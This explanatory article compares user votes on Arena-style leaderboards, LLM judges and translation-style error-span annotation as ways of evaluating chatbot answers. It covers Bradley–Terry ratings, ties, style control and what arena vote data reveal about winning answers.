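# User votes, LLM judges and translation-style human evaluation, and how well each explains why AI models' answers differ

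## Why open-ended answers are judged by votes and by other models

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to requests, or prompts. People who build, buy or study LLMs mostly compare the quality of their answers in two ways. Users read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, or another language model judges the answers. Both methods produce a winner and, over many prompts, a ranking, but they give much less information about why the winner won. Researchers in machine translation, who have compared machine-written text for decades, often ask professionals to mark the errors in each output, and some of them now argue that LLM evaluation should borrow from that practice.

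### Questions without an answer key

The usual test of a language model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and HumanEval has small programming problems, each with tests that a correct program must pass. A script can mark the answers, so a benchmark is cheap to run and easy to repeat.

Much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. Suppose a user types, "I have one free afternoon in Lisbon. What should I do?" Model A answers, "Walk up through Alfama to the castle and stay for the sunset." Model B answers, "Great choice! Start at Belém Tower on the Douro, eat a custard tart near the monastery, then ride a tram back into town for dinner." Both answers are usable, hundreds of others would be too, and nobody could list all the correct ones. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chatbot Arena* that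 for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard to establish, and sometimes there is none.

Tests with an answer key can also miss what users care about. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that benchmarks such as MMLU barely distinguished a raw model from the same model after training as a chat assistant, although users strongly preferred the assistant. In the paper's example, both models correctly answered that the money supply rises when the US central bank buys bonds. When a user then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, the raw model repeated itself about the money supply, while the assistant explained interest rates, inflation and jobs.

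Fixed question sets also become less able to distinguish the best models over time. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close together that chance could account for the gaps, and when those scores also approach the highest level that any model has reached. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap. They converted the result, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. The index was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. That count depends on how they handle uncertainty. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, which widens the margin of error. Under other settings, many benchmarks change category, though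 their order stays much the same.

Older benchmarks and smaller ones tended to be more saturated. Hiding the test questions made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the benchmarks had hidden questions. Benchmarks that ask for free text were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, so open-ended questions alone don't prevent saturation if the set of questions never changes.

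Test questions also leak into the text that models train on. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four base models (models that have not yet been trained as assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the official solutions, and in one case reproduced a typing error from the original. By this measure, 96% of HumanEval had leaked into ERNIE, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When the researchers scored every leaked question as zero, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This correction is strict, since a model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them, but the original ranking is clearly unreliable.

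### Why comparing words with a reference falls short

One way to score answers without an answer key is to write a good answer to each prompt, called a reference, and measure how closely other answers resemble it. Translation researchers have done this since 2002 with a formula called BLEU. It counts how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. The source sentence limits what a good translation can look like, so it is reasonable to expect some overlap with a good reference.

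A chat prompt sets no such limit. If the reference for the Lisbon question were "Spend it at the Gulbenkian museum, then sit in the gardens", neither A nor B would share even a two-word sequence with it, and basic BLEU would give both of them zero. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared several automatic scores with people's ratings of replies in two sets of conversations. On Twitter conversations, the best version of BLEU reached a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings. On technical-support chats, no score had a correlation that could be distinguished from chance. The human raters, split into two groups, correlated at about 0.95 with each other, so disagreement among raters does not explain the weak results. A later comparison of whole dialogue systems, *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), gives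 a correlation of −0.88 between human ratings and the four-word version of BLEU, so the systems people rated higher tended to get lower BLEU scores.

Word overlap can still help predict which answer users prefer, however. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, took 889 prompts on which users had already voted between two answers, had several LLMs write references, and checked which of the original two answers BLEU scored higher. With five references, BLEU matched the user's vote 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. With a single reference from a small, weak model, BLEU's match rate fell to 60.9%. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, probably because equivalent expressions can be written quite differently.

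Results from specialised subjects are mixed. For German legal cases, *BenGER* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 between BLEU and human grades over 45 solutions, but some agreement was expected because the graders and the formula used the same reference solution. On statistics problems, *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that BLEU and similar scores matched human marks much less closely than LLM judges did. Overlap scoring seems to work to the extent that good references exist. For a prompt a user has just typed, only another strong model can supply references quickly, and it is then easy to ask that model to judge the answer directly.

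### What a vote, a judge and an annotator each record

The largest voting platform began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A user types any prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models, a comparison known as a battle. In the original design, described by Chiang and colleagues, the user could vote for either answer, declare a tie, or choose "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names are revealed count towards the rankings, which come from a statistical model of wins and losses. If the user in the Lisbon example prefers B, the record consists of the prompt, the two answers and B's win.

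An LLM judge is a language model instructed to evaluate answers. Zheng and colleagues, who made the first systematic study of LLM judges, distinguished three set-ups. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees both answers and chooses the better one or declares a tie. It may instead score a single answer. Or it may receive a reference solution to help with the grading, which is useful for mathematics. Besides giving a verdict, the judge usually states its reasons in a few sentences, for instance that B "offers a fuller plan with a concrete food suggestion".

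In translation-style evaluation, a trained annotator reads each answer and marks every faulty stretch of text, called an error span. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts give each span a category and a severity. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced a simpler protocol, ESA, in which annotators mark only the severity of each span and then score the whole output. An ESA annotator reading the Lisbon answers would mark "the Douro" in B as a serious error, because Lisbon lies on the Tagus and the Douro flows through Porto. The annotator might also mark "Great choice!" as a minor error, find nothing wrong in A, and give A the higher score. The annotator would not record the custard tart, because a good suggestion is not an error.

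So the three methods can disagree about which answer is better, and they also leave behind different kinds of evidence.

### Why votes and judges prevail

Votes bring in questions that no developer could have trained on. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. Roughly three quarters of each day's prompts had no close match among prompts from earlier days, and fewer than 1% appeared in popular benchmarks. These percentages are approximate because matches were identified by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, with a cut-off that staff chose by looking through examples. Fresh prompts make it hard to memorise answers, but a developer can still tune a model to what voters tend to like.

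Users also cast many votes, because they get free access to the models in return. The platform's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations by mid-2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses the leaderboard.

LLM judges are attractive mainly because they are cheap and fast. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compares the cost of human and LLM judges for checking whether an image supports a model's written rationale. Three human raters, at a minute each and $12 an hour, would cost about $0.60 per item, while a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.017 and took two seconds. Experts cost far more. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made about 3,000 judgements of legal texts, and the estimated value of their time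 was $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgement, even though they marked no error spans. ESA reduces the cost of annotation somewhat, because it was 32% faster than MQM in its developers' tests and does not need annotators with MQM training, but a person still has to read every output closely.

Pairwise voting also doesn't require people to agree on what makes an answer good. Chiang and colleagues chose it because they doubted they could get a large crowd of strangers to apply one grading rubric. Under Arena's current instructions, in *How It Works*, users only decide which answer "best fits your needs". Choosing the better of two answers is also easier than placing one answer on a scale, and Zheng and colleagues expected single-answer scores to shift more than pairwise judgments when the judge model changes. The drawback is the number of possible pairs, which is 1,225 for 50 models.

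An LLM judge does need written instructions, but these can be as loose as a request to pick the more helpful answer. The same judge can then assess travel tips, poems and program code without a separate marking scheme for each. This flexibility helped LLM judges spread well beyond rankings. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how developers now also use the judges' verdicts as a training signal and to filter machine-written training data. Models trained this way can therefore pick up a judge's unexplained preferences.

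Voters need no common criteria, so each vote rests on a private standard that the platform doesn't record. Someone who wants a quick tip and someone who is planning a whole day may vote in opposite ways on the Lisbon answers, but both votes enter the same count. A tie is even less informative. Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) analysed Arena data in *Déjà Vu* and found that the average share of ties across the six most common languages rose from 29% in 2023 to 40% in 2024. They interpret this as a loss of signal as the models become closer in quality.

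### Three questions of explanation

"Why did B win?" is really several questions, and it helps to keep them apart.

Output B is twice as long as output A, opens with a compliment, proposes several stops instead of one walk, mentions food and names the wrong river. Anyone can check these differences by reading the two outputs, without knowing which one won.

A researcher can't tell from a single vote which difference between the answers decided it. The user may have liked the mention of the custard tart, the length or the friendly tone, and may not have noticed the mention of the river. To separate these explanations, the researcher has to change one feature and ask again, or look for patterns across many votes.

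The wrong river is a fault whether or not it influenced anyone. The extra length could be a fault or a merit, because it helps a reader who wants a plan but wastes the time of one who wants a single idea. The vote for B doesn't show whether either difference is a fault, and it counts in favour of an answer that contains a factual error.

An LLM judge appears to have the advantage here because it gives a reason with its verdict. Zheng and colleagues named explainability as one of the method's two key benefits, along with scalability. But a faithful explanation has to name what produced the verdict, and a reason can be true of the answer without doing so. B does offer a fuller plan, but if the judge would have chosen whichever answer came first, the plan doesn't explain the choice. According to *Codifying the Judge* (2026), one of the main weaknesses of LLM judges is that it is hard to verify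 whether the verdict relies on the rationale at all.

Kreutzer and colleagues, several of whom come from translation research, contrast the two fields most directly. They write that evaluations of LLMs typically rely on user preferences in an arena or on "automatic judges with limited explainability". Translation researchers, by comparison, built software for comparing two systems' outputs side by side on particular examples, and test suites that probe one capability at a time. When Zheng and colleagues call LLM judges explainable, they mean that the judge's output includes an explanation a person can read. Kreutzer and colleagues want an account of where two models differ, which a collection of separate justifications does not provide, even if every one of them is faithful.

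They also concede that the analogy has limits. Open-ended tasks are more ambiguous than translation, where the criteria can be tied to a definite reference, so not every method will transfer equally well. In the Lisbon example, an annotator can use a map to correct what an answer says about the river, but has no source text for checking whether one walk is too little for an afternoon.

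## What a rating computed from votes contains

Arena turns its votes into one number per model and sorts the leaderboard by that number. The calculation needs little information about each battle. The example program that comes with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the leaderboard, loads three columns of data: the first model's name, the second model's name, and the winner. It doesn't use the prompt or the two answers.

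### From battles to strengths

The platform picks the two models in each battle, and it doesn't pick all pairs equally often. Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on closely matched pairs, because the result of a close contest stays uncertain for longer. They then developed a rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, this rule needed 4,400 battles to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The difference was much smaller for the models' overall scores, with 16,400 battles against 17,200.

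The user then votes. Anyone who can't decide after the first pair of answers can keep chatting with both models, so one vote sometimes covers several exchanges.

The most direct summary of these votes is a table with the win rate for every pair of models. Such a table is large and doesn't by itself put the models in order. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, replaces it with one strength number for each competitor. If model A has strength ξ_A and model B has strength ξ_B, then

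P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

Two models of equal strength each have a one-half chance of winning. The chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two strengths, so adding the same amount to every model's strength doesn't change it.

The program looks for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles. If A's true chance of winning is p, the logarithm of the probability of these results is 60 ln p + 40 ln(1 − p), apart from a constant. This is −69.3 at p = 0.5 and peaks at −67.3 when p = 0.6, so the best estimate of the gap in strength is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With many models, the program adds up a term for each battle and adjusts all the strengths together, so A's strength also depends on B's results against other models. Chiang and colleagues divide each term by the probability that the platform would pick that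 pair. Otherwise the pairs that users see most often would dominate the result.

Arena publishes the strengths on the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings. The conversion multiplies each strength by 400/ln 10, which is about 174, and adds a constant. The formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. On this scale, 60 wins in 100 are worth a lead of about 70 points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A rating of 1500 means nothing on its own, since the constant is arbitrary.

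The platform at first used Elo's method too, which updates both models' ratings after every battle, by more when the result is more surprising. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that such a running score never settles on a model's true strength. A rating calculated from all the battles at once does settle on it, provided the model has a single true strength.

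### How far apart the leading models are

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's leaderboards, gives the ratings for 23 to 29 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on the text leaderboard with 1527 points, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 22nd with 1488. The gap of 39 points gives

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.799) ≈ 0.556

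so the model in first place should beat the one in 22nd place about 56 times in 100. The same calculation for other places on that leaderboard gives the following chances.

| Place | Model | Rating | Chance that first place beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 51.0% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 | 53.7% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | 1488 | 55.6% |
| 30 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1482 | 56.4% |

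Even these figures overstate how often users pick the leader, because a tie counts as half a win for each model. If 35 of 100 battles between the first- and 22nd-placed models end in a tie, the formula's 56 "wins" for the leader are about 38 real wins plus half of the 35 ties. The lower-placed model wins the remaining 27 battles.

The ratings are also estimates from a limited number of votes, and the bootstrap is one way to measure how much chance affects them. It draws battles at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It then recalculates the ratings and repeats the process many times. If a model's rating varies widely between repetitions, the original rating is uncertain. Chiang and colleagues compared the bootstrap with a direct formula, the "sandwich" estimator, and chose the formula because it gave narrower confidence intervals in large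 samples. Given enough votes, the formula also remains valid when the real win rates don't follow the Bradley–Terry curve.

On the November leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,255 votes and an interval of ±10 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,109 votes and an interval of ±3. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" next to each rank, showing the best and worst places the intervals allow. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, was eighth with a rating of 1502 ± 8. Only the top two models had intervals entirely above 1510, the upper end of Fable 5.2's interval, so it might belong in third place.

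A model can also fall in the ranking while its rating barely changes. In early September, IT之家 listed Kimi K3 in 12th place with 1489 points. By late November it had 1488 points but was 22nd, because newer models had entered above it.

The intervals account only for chance in which battles took place. They do not account for differences between voters and other users, and a narrow interval does not guarantee that the ranking would stay the same if a few votes were removed.

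### One strength per model

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each competitor has one strength, which is the same for every prompt, voter and opponent. Under this assumption, if A beats B in 60% of battles and B beats C in 60%, then A must beat C in 69%, because the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Real votes on language models can contradict this prediction.

The assumption fails most obviously when models are good at different things. In this invented example, models P and Q meet in 200 battles.

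| Type of prompt | Battles | Wins for P | Wins for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Travel advice | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| All prompts | 200 | 100 | 100 |

P and Q receive the same rating, although a programmer should choose P and a traveller should choose Q. Their equal ratings also depend on which prompts users send. If 150 of the 200 prompts had been about code, P would have won 120 battles and led by about 70 points without any change in either model.

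The gap between two real models also varies by task. When Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Meta's Llama 2 70B on several topics, GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. Each figure comes from only 30 prompts, judged by another version of GPT-4, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. In late November, Gemini 4 Carbon was 25 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Arena's text leaderboard but 53 points behind on its separate leaderboard for building web pages. Arena tested Claude at different effort settings on the two leaderboards, which may explain part of the reversal.

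Settings can change which model wins, even when the prompts stay the same. One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Kreutzer and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge answers in Portuguese from two small models, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen won 57% of the comparisons at a temperature of 0.75 but only 40% at 1.0. A rating therefore applies to a model with particular settings, and Arena lists some models several times for this reason.

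Voters differ, as prompts do. Suppose 100 users ask for ideas for an afternoon in Lisbon and see the same two answers. Fifty want one quick idea and choose A, while the other fifty want a fuller plan and choose B. The votes split 50 to 50, and the split would probably be about the same if none of the users could see any difference and they all voted at random. The ratings therefore come out level whether the difference in length matters to every voter or to none.

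Disagreement among voters can even produce a cycle of preferences. Imagine three groups of equal size, whose members rank three models as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three equally large groups of voters rank models A, B and C. Group 1 ranks them A, B, C, group 2 ranks them B, C, A, and group 3 ranks them C, A, B. Every voter has a consistent order, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No three strength numbers can reproduce these results. If voters compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three models the same rating and predicts an even contest for every pair.

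It is hard to say how common such cycles are among users' votes. The win rates Chiang and colleagues published include one, in which Claude 2.1 beat Mixtral 8x7B in 52% of battles, Mixtral beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 51%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Claude 2.1 in 51%. But each pair had only 351 to 869 battles, so three evenly matched models could easily produce the same figures by chance.

Even when the assumption of a single strength is wrong, the calculation finds the strengths that come closest to the real win rates, with all pairs weighted equally. So the rating remains a reasonable summary of average preference, but it can't answer any of the three questions of explanation. It can't show what differs between two models' outputs, because the program never receives the outputs. It also can't show which difference influenced voters, though researchers can recover a little of this by adding features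 such as length to the calculation, a method known as style control. And it separates faults from merits no better than a single vote does.

### What a tie means

Ties are too common to ignore. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 160,000 Arena battles in three sets, covering text chat, web search and questions about images. Between 30% and 40% of the battles in each set were ties.

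Rating systems usually treat a tie as a sign that the two models are equally good. Under Elo, a model with a 56% chance of winning loses points to its opponent if it ties, because it has done worse than expected. The Bradley–Terry formula covers only wins and losses, and the platform has counted a tie as one of each. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) criticises this neglect of ties and proposes a rating model in which a tie has its own probability. In the simplest models of this kind, ties are most likely between equally strong competitors.

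Tang and colleagues suspected that a tie mostly reflects the prompt rather than the models. If a user asks for the capital of Portugal, almost any two models will give the same correct answer, even if one is much more capable than the other.

To test this, they went through the battles in chronological order, using the current ratings to predict a win, a loss or a tie before each battle and updating the ratings after it. They did this with Elo, a running version of Bradley–Terry, and two other rating systems from competitive games. One of these was TrueSkill, which translation researchers have also used to rank systems at WMT, their annual evaluation campaign. Then they repeated the test but left the ratings unchanged after every tie. Accuracy improved by between 0.5% and 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though the predictions still had to include ties. For Bradley–Terry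 on the search battles, it rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Accuracy should have fallen if ties showed that two models were equally strong. Leaving out the same number of battles at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come from using less data.

They also had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts of 3,000 text battles for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the two models' ratings had hardly any effect, with ties becoming slightly rarer only in the tenth of battles where the gap was largest.

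These results make it hard to treat every tie as evidence of equal strength, but they explain only a small part of why users choose a tie. Most of the other difficulty and subjectivity levels showed no clear relation with ties, and the gain in accuracy was about one percentage point or less in most cases. Arena also deliberately pairs similar models, so the data may contain too few battles between unequal models to show how much the gap in strength matters. The accuracy test used ratings that change after every battle, whereas Arena calculates its leaderboard from all battles at once.

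Kreutzer and colleagues suggest a third reading, in which the method of voting is at fault. In battles from the summer of 2024, 27% to 43% ended in ties, depending on the language. Kreutzer and colleagues think a vote between two answers may be too coarse to register small differences, or that users are often unsure. On this reading, two answers can differ in ways that matter and still tie.

Ties rose from 29% to 40%, which Kreutzer and colleagues attribute to models becoming closer in quality. The rise fits the account by Tang and colleagues just as well, because more prompts become easy for both models in a battle as models improve. The 2023 and 2024 battles involved different models, prompts and users, so the figures can't separate these explanations. A better test would give the same prompts to pairs of weaker models and pairs of stronger models, with a similar gap in strength within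 each pair.

A tie is weak evidence of why answers differ, because it can stand for very different situations. The user may have received the same answer twice, or may have valued A's brevity about as much as B's fuller plan. A user who chooses "both are bad" has rejected both answers, but that information is lost if the analysis allows only wins, losses and ties.

### Choosing a model without knowing why it wins

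Many people who consult a leaderboard don't need an explanation. Kreutzer and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Gehrmann and others on the difference between "selecting the best model and characterizing how good this model really is". A company that wants one model for a general chat service has to select, and all its customers will get the same model, so their average preference is close to what the company needs to know. It may even be right that opposite tastes cancel out, because if half the customers prefer one model and half prefer another, equally strongly, neither choice will please more customers.

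The company can also weigh a rating against the price. In the November list from IT之家, Gemini 4 Carbon cost $2 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one), while Claude Fable 5 cost $10 and was rated 23 points lower. This comparison is useful to a buyer whose users resemble Arena's voters, whatever the reasons behind the votes, but that resemblance is uncertain. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and warned that prompts from a public chat site may not represent specialised work.

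A developer whose model keeps losing cannot tell from its lower rating what to change, and has to look for patterns in the prompts and answers. Outside researchers can do this only in part, because Arena's policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, provides for releasing only a fraction of the data.

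## What arena data show about winning answers

Arena and some smaller platforms have released some of their battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. Researchers can count features of the two answers in each battle, such as words or headings, and look for those that winners have more of than losers. The researchers in these studies don't rewrite answers to see whether the votes change, so their results only show which features are associated with winning.

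### Adding length and formatting to the ratings

In the summer of 2024 the small, cheap GPT-4o-mini stood high on Chatbot Arena, while Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience with them suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the research group that ran the platform at the time, examined whether presentation explained this. Its method, style control, adds four comparisons between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

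P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

As before, ξ_A and ξ_B are the strengths of the two models. The term z₁ compares the lengths of the answers, and the other three terms compare their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the program divides the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, then puts the result on a common scale. Before this scaling, a difference of 20 tokens gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

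The program estimates the coefficients γ and the models' strengths together. If γ₁ is positive, the longer answer tends to win when the models are equally strong and the formatting is the same. Each model's strength describes how it would do against opponents whose answers matched its own in length and formatting.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. Between two equally strong models, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation would win about 56% of the time. That equals an advantage of 43 rating points, slightly more than the gap between first and 22nd place in November 2026, although the coefficient comes from much older votes. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists more than tripled to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain lists and the coefficient then included some of the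 effect of length.

Some ranks changed considerably, as these examples from the overall leaderboard show. Models could share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length, even though length had the larger coefficient. How far a model moves also depends on how much its answers differ in length and formatting from those of models ranked near it.

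Arena now publishes its leaderboards for text, questions about images, web search and documents both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the platform made the version without style control the default for web search in August 2025, because style had a different effect there than in ordinary chat. Rival platforms have also adopted style control, including the one described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

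In May 2026 Arena extended the method to two features unrelated to writing style. It had begun to turn some ordinary chats with a single model into battles. In these battles voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The rating model now has a coefficient for each tendency. The correction for position is easy to defend because appearing on the left can't make an answer better, whereas extra length or clear headings sometimes can.

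Whether a feature makes an answer better can also depend on the prompt. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji count and tone, as labelled by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to the ranking model. With these controls, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones in 54%. Arena suggests that some users had typed prompts such as "Roast me", for which a rude answer is appropriate.

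### Overlapping features in 137,000 French votes

Compar:IA is an arena that the French government opened to the public in 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of its French-language votes, excluding ties. They measured only the text users had seen when they voted, because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards. They measured thirteen features, covering formatting, length, readability, sentence length and vocabulary variety. They then jointly estimated the features' coefficients and the strengths of 116 models.

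The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than the competing answer. If the two answers were otherwise evenly matched, an 11% increase in the odds would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With all 13 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
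| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The last column uses only the 127,092 battles that had every language measure. The smaller set doesn't explain why the figure for bold fell, because the figure was still +20.4% on that set when the model included only formatting.

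Most of the formatting figures shrink sharply from left to right. An answer with headings usually also has bold text and lists, and is longer, so the figure for each feature on its own reflects the association of the whole group. The regression divides that association among features that seldom occur apart, and the division changes with each feature added. With all thirteen included, the figure for lists is too small to distinguish from zero, but this doesn't show that users don't care about lists.

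The result for vocabulary variety was more robust. Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, which is almost unrelated to an answer's total length. The result stayed between +11.7% and +16.8% when they used another measure of variety, left out common function words, or left out capitalised words as a rough way to exclude names. But technical or specific terms also raise measured variety, so voters may have been responding to more specific content rather than richer language.

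Averages over all battles also hide differences between situations. With all thirteen features in the model, the figure for bold was +15.8% when users voted after one exchange but +3.1% when they voted after several. Users choose whether to continue a chat, so this doesn't prove that longer chats make formatting matter less. Code blocks had almost no association with votes overall, but a positive one for programming requests (+13.1%) and a negative one for writing tasks (−6.1%). These two figures are tentative because a simple keyword rule sorted the prompts into tasks.

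All these features together only slightly improve predictions of a single vote. The model with formatting correctly predicted the winner in 63.5% of the battles it was fitted to, and the model with all thirteen features did so in 64.2%. The outcomes of the remaining third or so must depend on the content of the answers, the voter's taste, unmeasured features, and chance.

The ranking changed much more, with 36 of the 116 models moving by ten places or more under the full adjustment. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Many models have similar ratings, so a modest correction can move a model past dozens of others.

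### Are adjusted rankings closer to capability?

Compar:IA's public leaderboard applies style control by default. In late July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. This looks like a correction to people who expect GPT-5.3 to be the stronger model because of other evaluations and its reputation. But even with style control, the leaderboard still had odd results, such as ranking the light Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite far above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

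Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether presentation had distorted the raw ranking by comparing their rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. If it had, the adjusted ranking should agree better with measures of capability. Their main measure was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and covered 38 of the models. The correlation with the index fell from 0.717 for the raw ranking to 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation across 32 models fell from 0.753 to 0.741 and 0.664.

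Adjusting for formatting lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven usable benchmarks, but none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from zero, and several benchmarks covered only ten to seventeen of the models. The test also excluded the most interesting cases, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, which were not matched to the Epoch index. These results provide no evidence that adjustment makes the ranking a better measure of capability, and only weak evidence that it makes the ranking worse. Adjustment slightly raised the correlation with Arena's rankings in all four comparisons, but chance could explain those increases too.

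Benchmarks are an imperfect standard for judging adjusted rankings. A model can be good at science questions and still write poor travel advice, so an adjusted ranking could describe the quality of everyday answers more accurately while agreeing less with GPQA. Still, the usual argument for trusting an adjusted ranking is that it is closer to real ability, and the best available test doesn't support that.

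### Accuracy, and users who want different things

Style control treats all users as having the same taste, so if some like tables and others dislike them, those preferences cancel out in the coefficient, as they do in a rating. It also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, tried to supply both. They used 128,317 English battles between 105 models, from data that Arena released for the summers of 2024 and 2025. For each of the 256,634 answers they measured thirteen features of style, and a language model, GLM 5.2, scored its factual accuracy from 0 to 10. In simplified form, they gave an answer this value for a particular user:

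value = model's own effect + Σ (user's taste × style feature) − user's accuracy weight × L(score)

L is the loss from inaccuracy, which is zero for a score of 10 and grows as the score falls. The larger the difference in value between two answers, the more likely the user is to choose the better one, though a user can also reject both. Tastes vary by prompt type and by user, and the program estimates their average and spread.

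Accuracy had the largest effect on users' choices, mainly when an answer was bad. Between otherwise similar answers, an average user would choose one scored 7 for accuracy over one scored 3 about 73% of the time, but would choose a perfect 10 over a 7 only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer would win 60% of the time, a slightly larger effect than raising accuracy from 7 to 10. Accuracy had less effect on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win.

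Users' estimated tastes differed widely. An average user would prefer an answer with a table 54% of the time, yet 42% of users would rather have the answer without one. About 46% disliked emoji, and only 9% preferred shorter answers. The model estimated that 16% of users give accuracy no weight, but this estimate depends on assuming that no user prefers inaccurate answers. A version without that assumption fitted the data equally well and estimated that 10% of users mildly prefer inaccurate answers.

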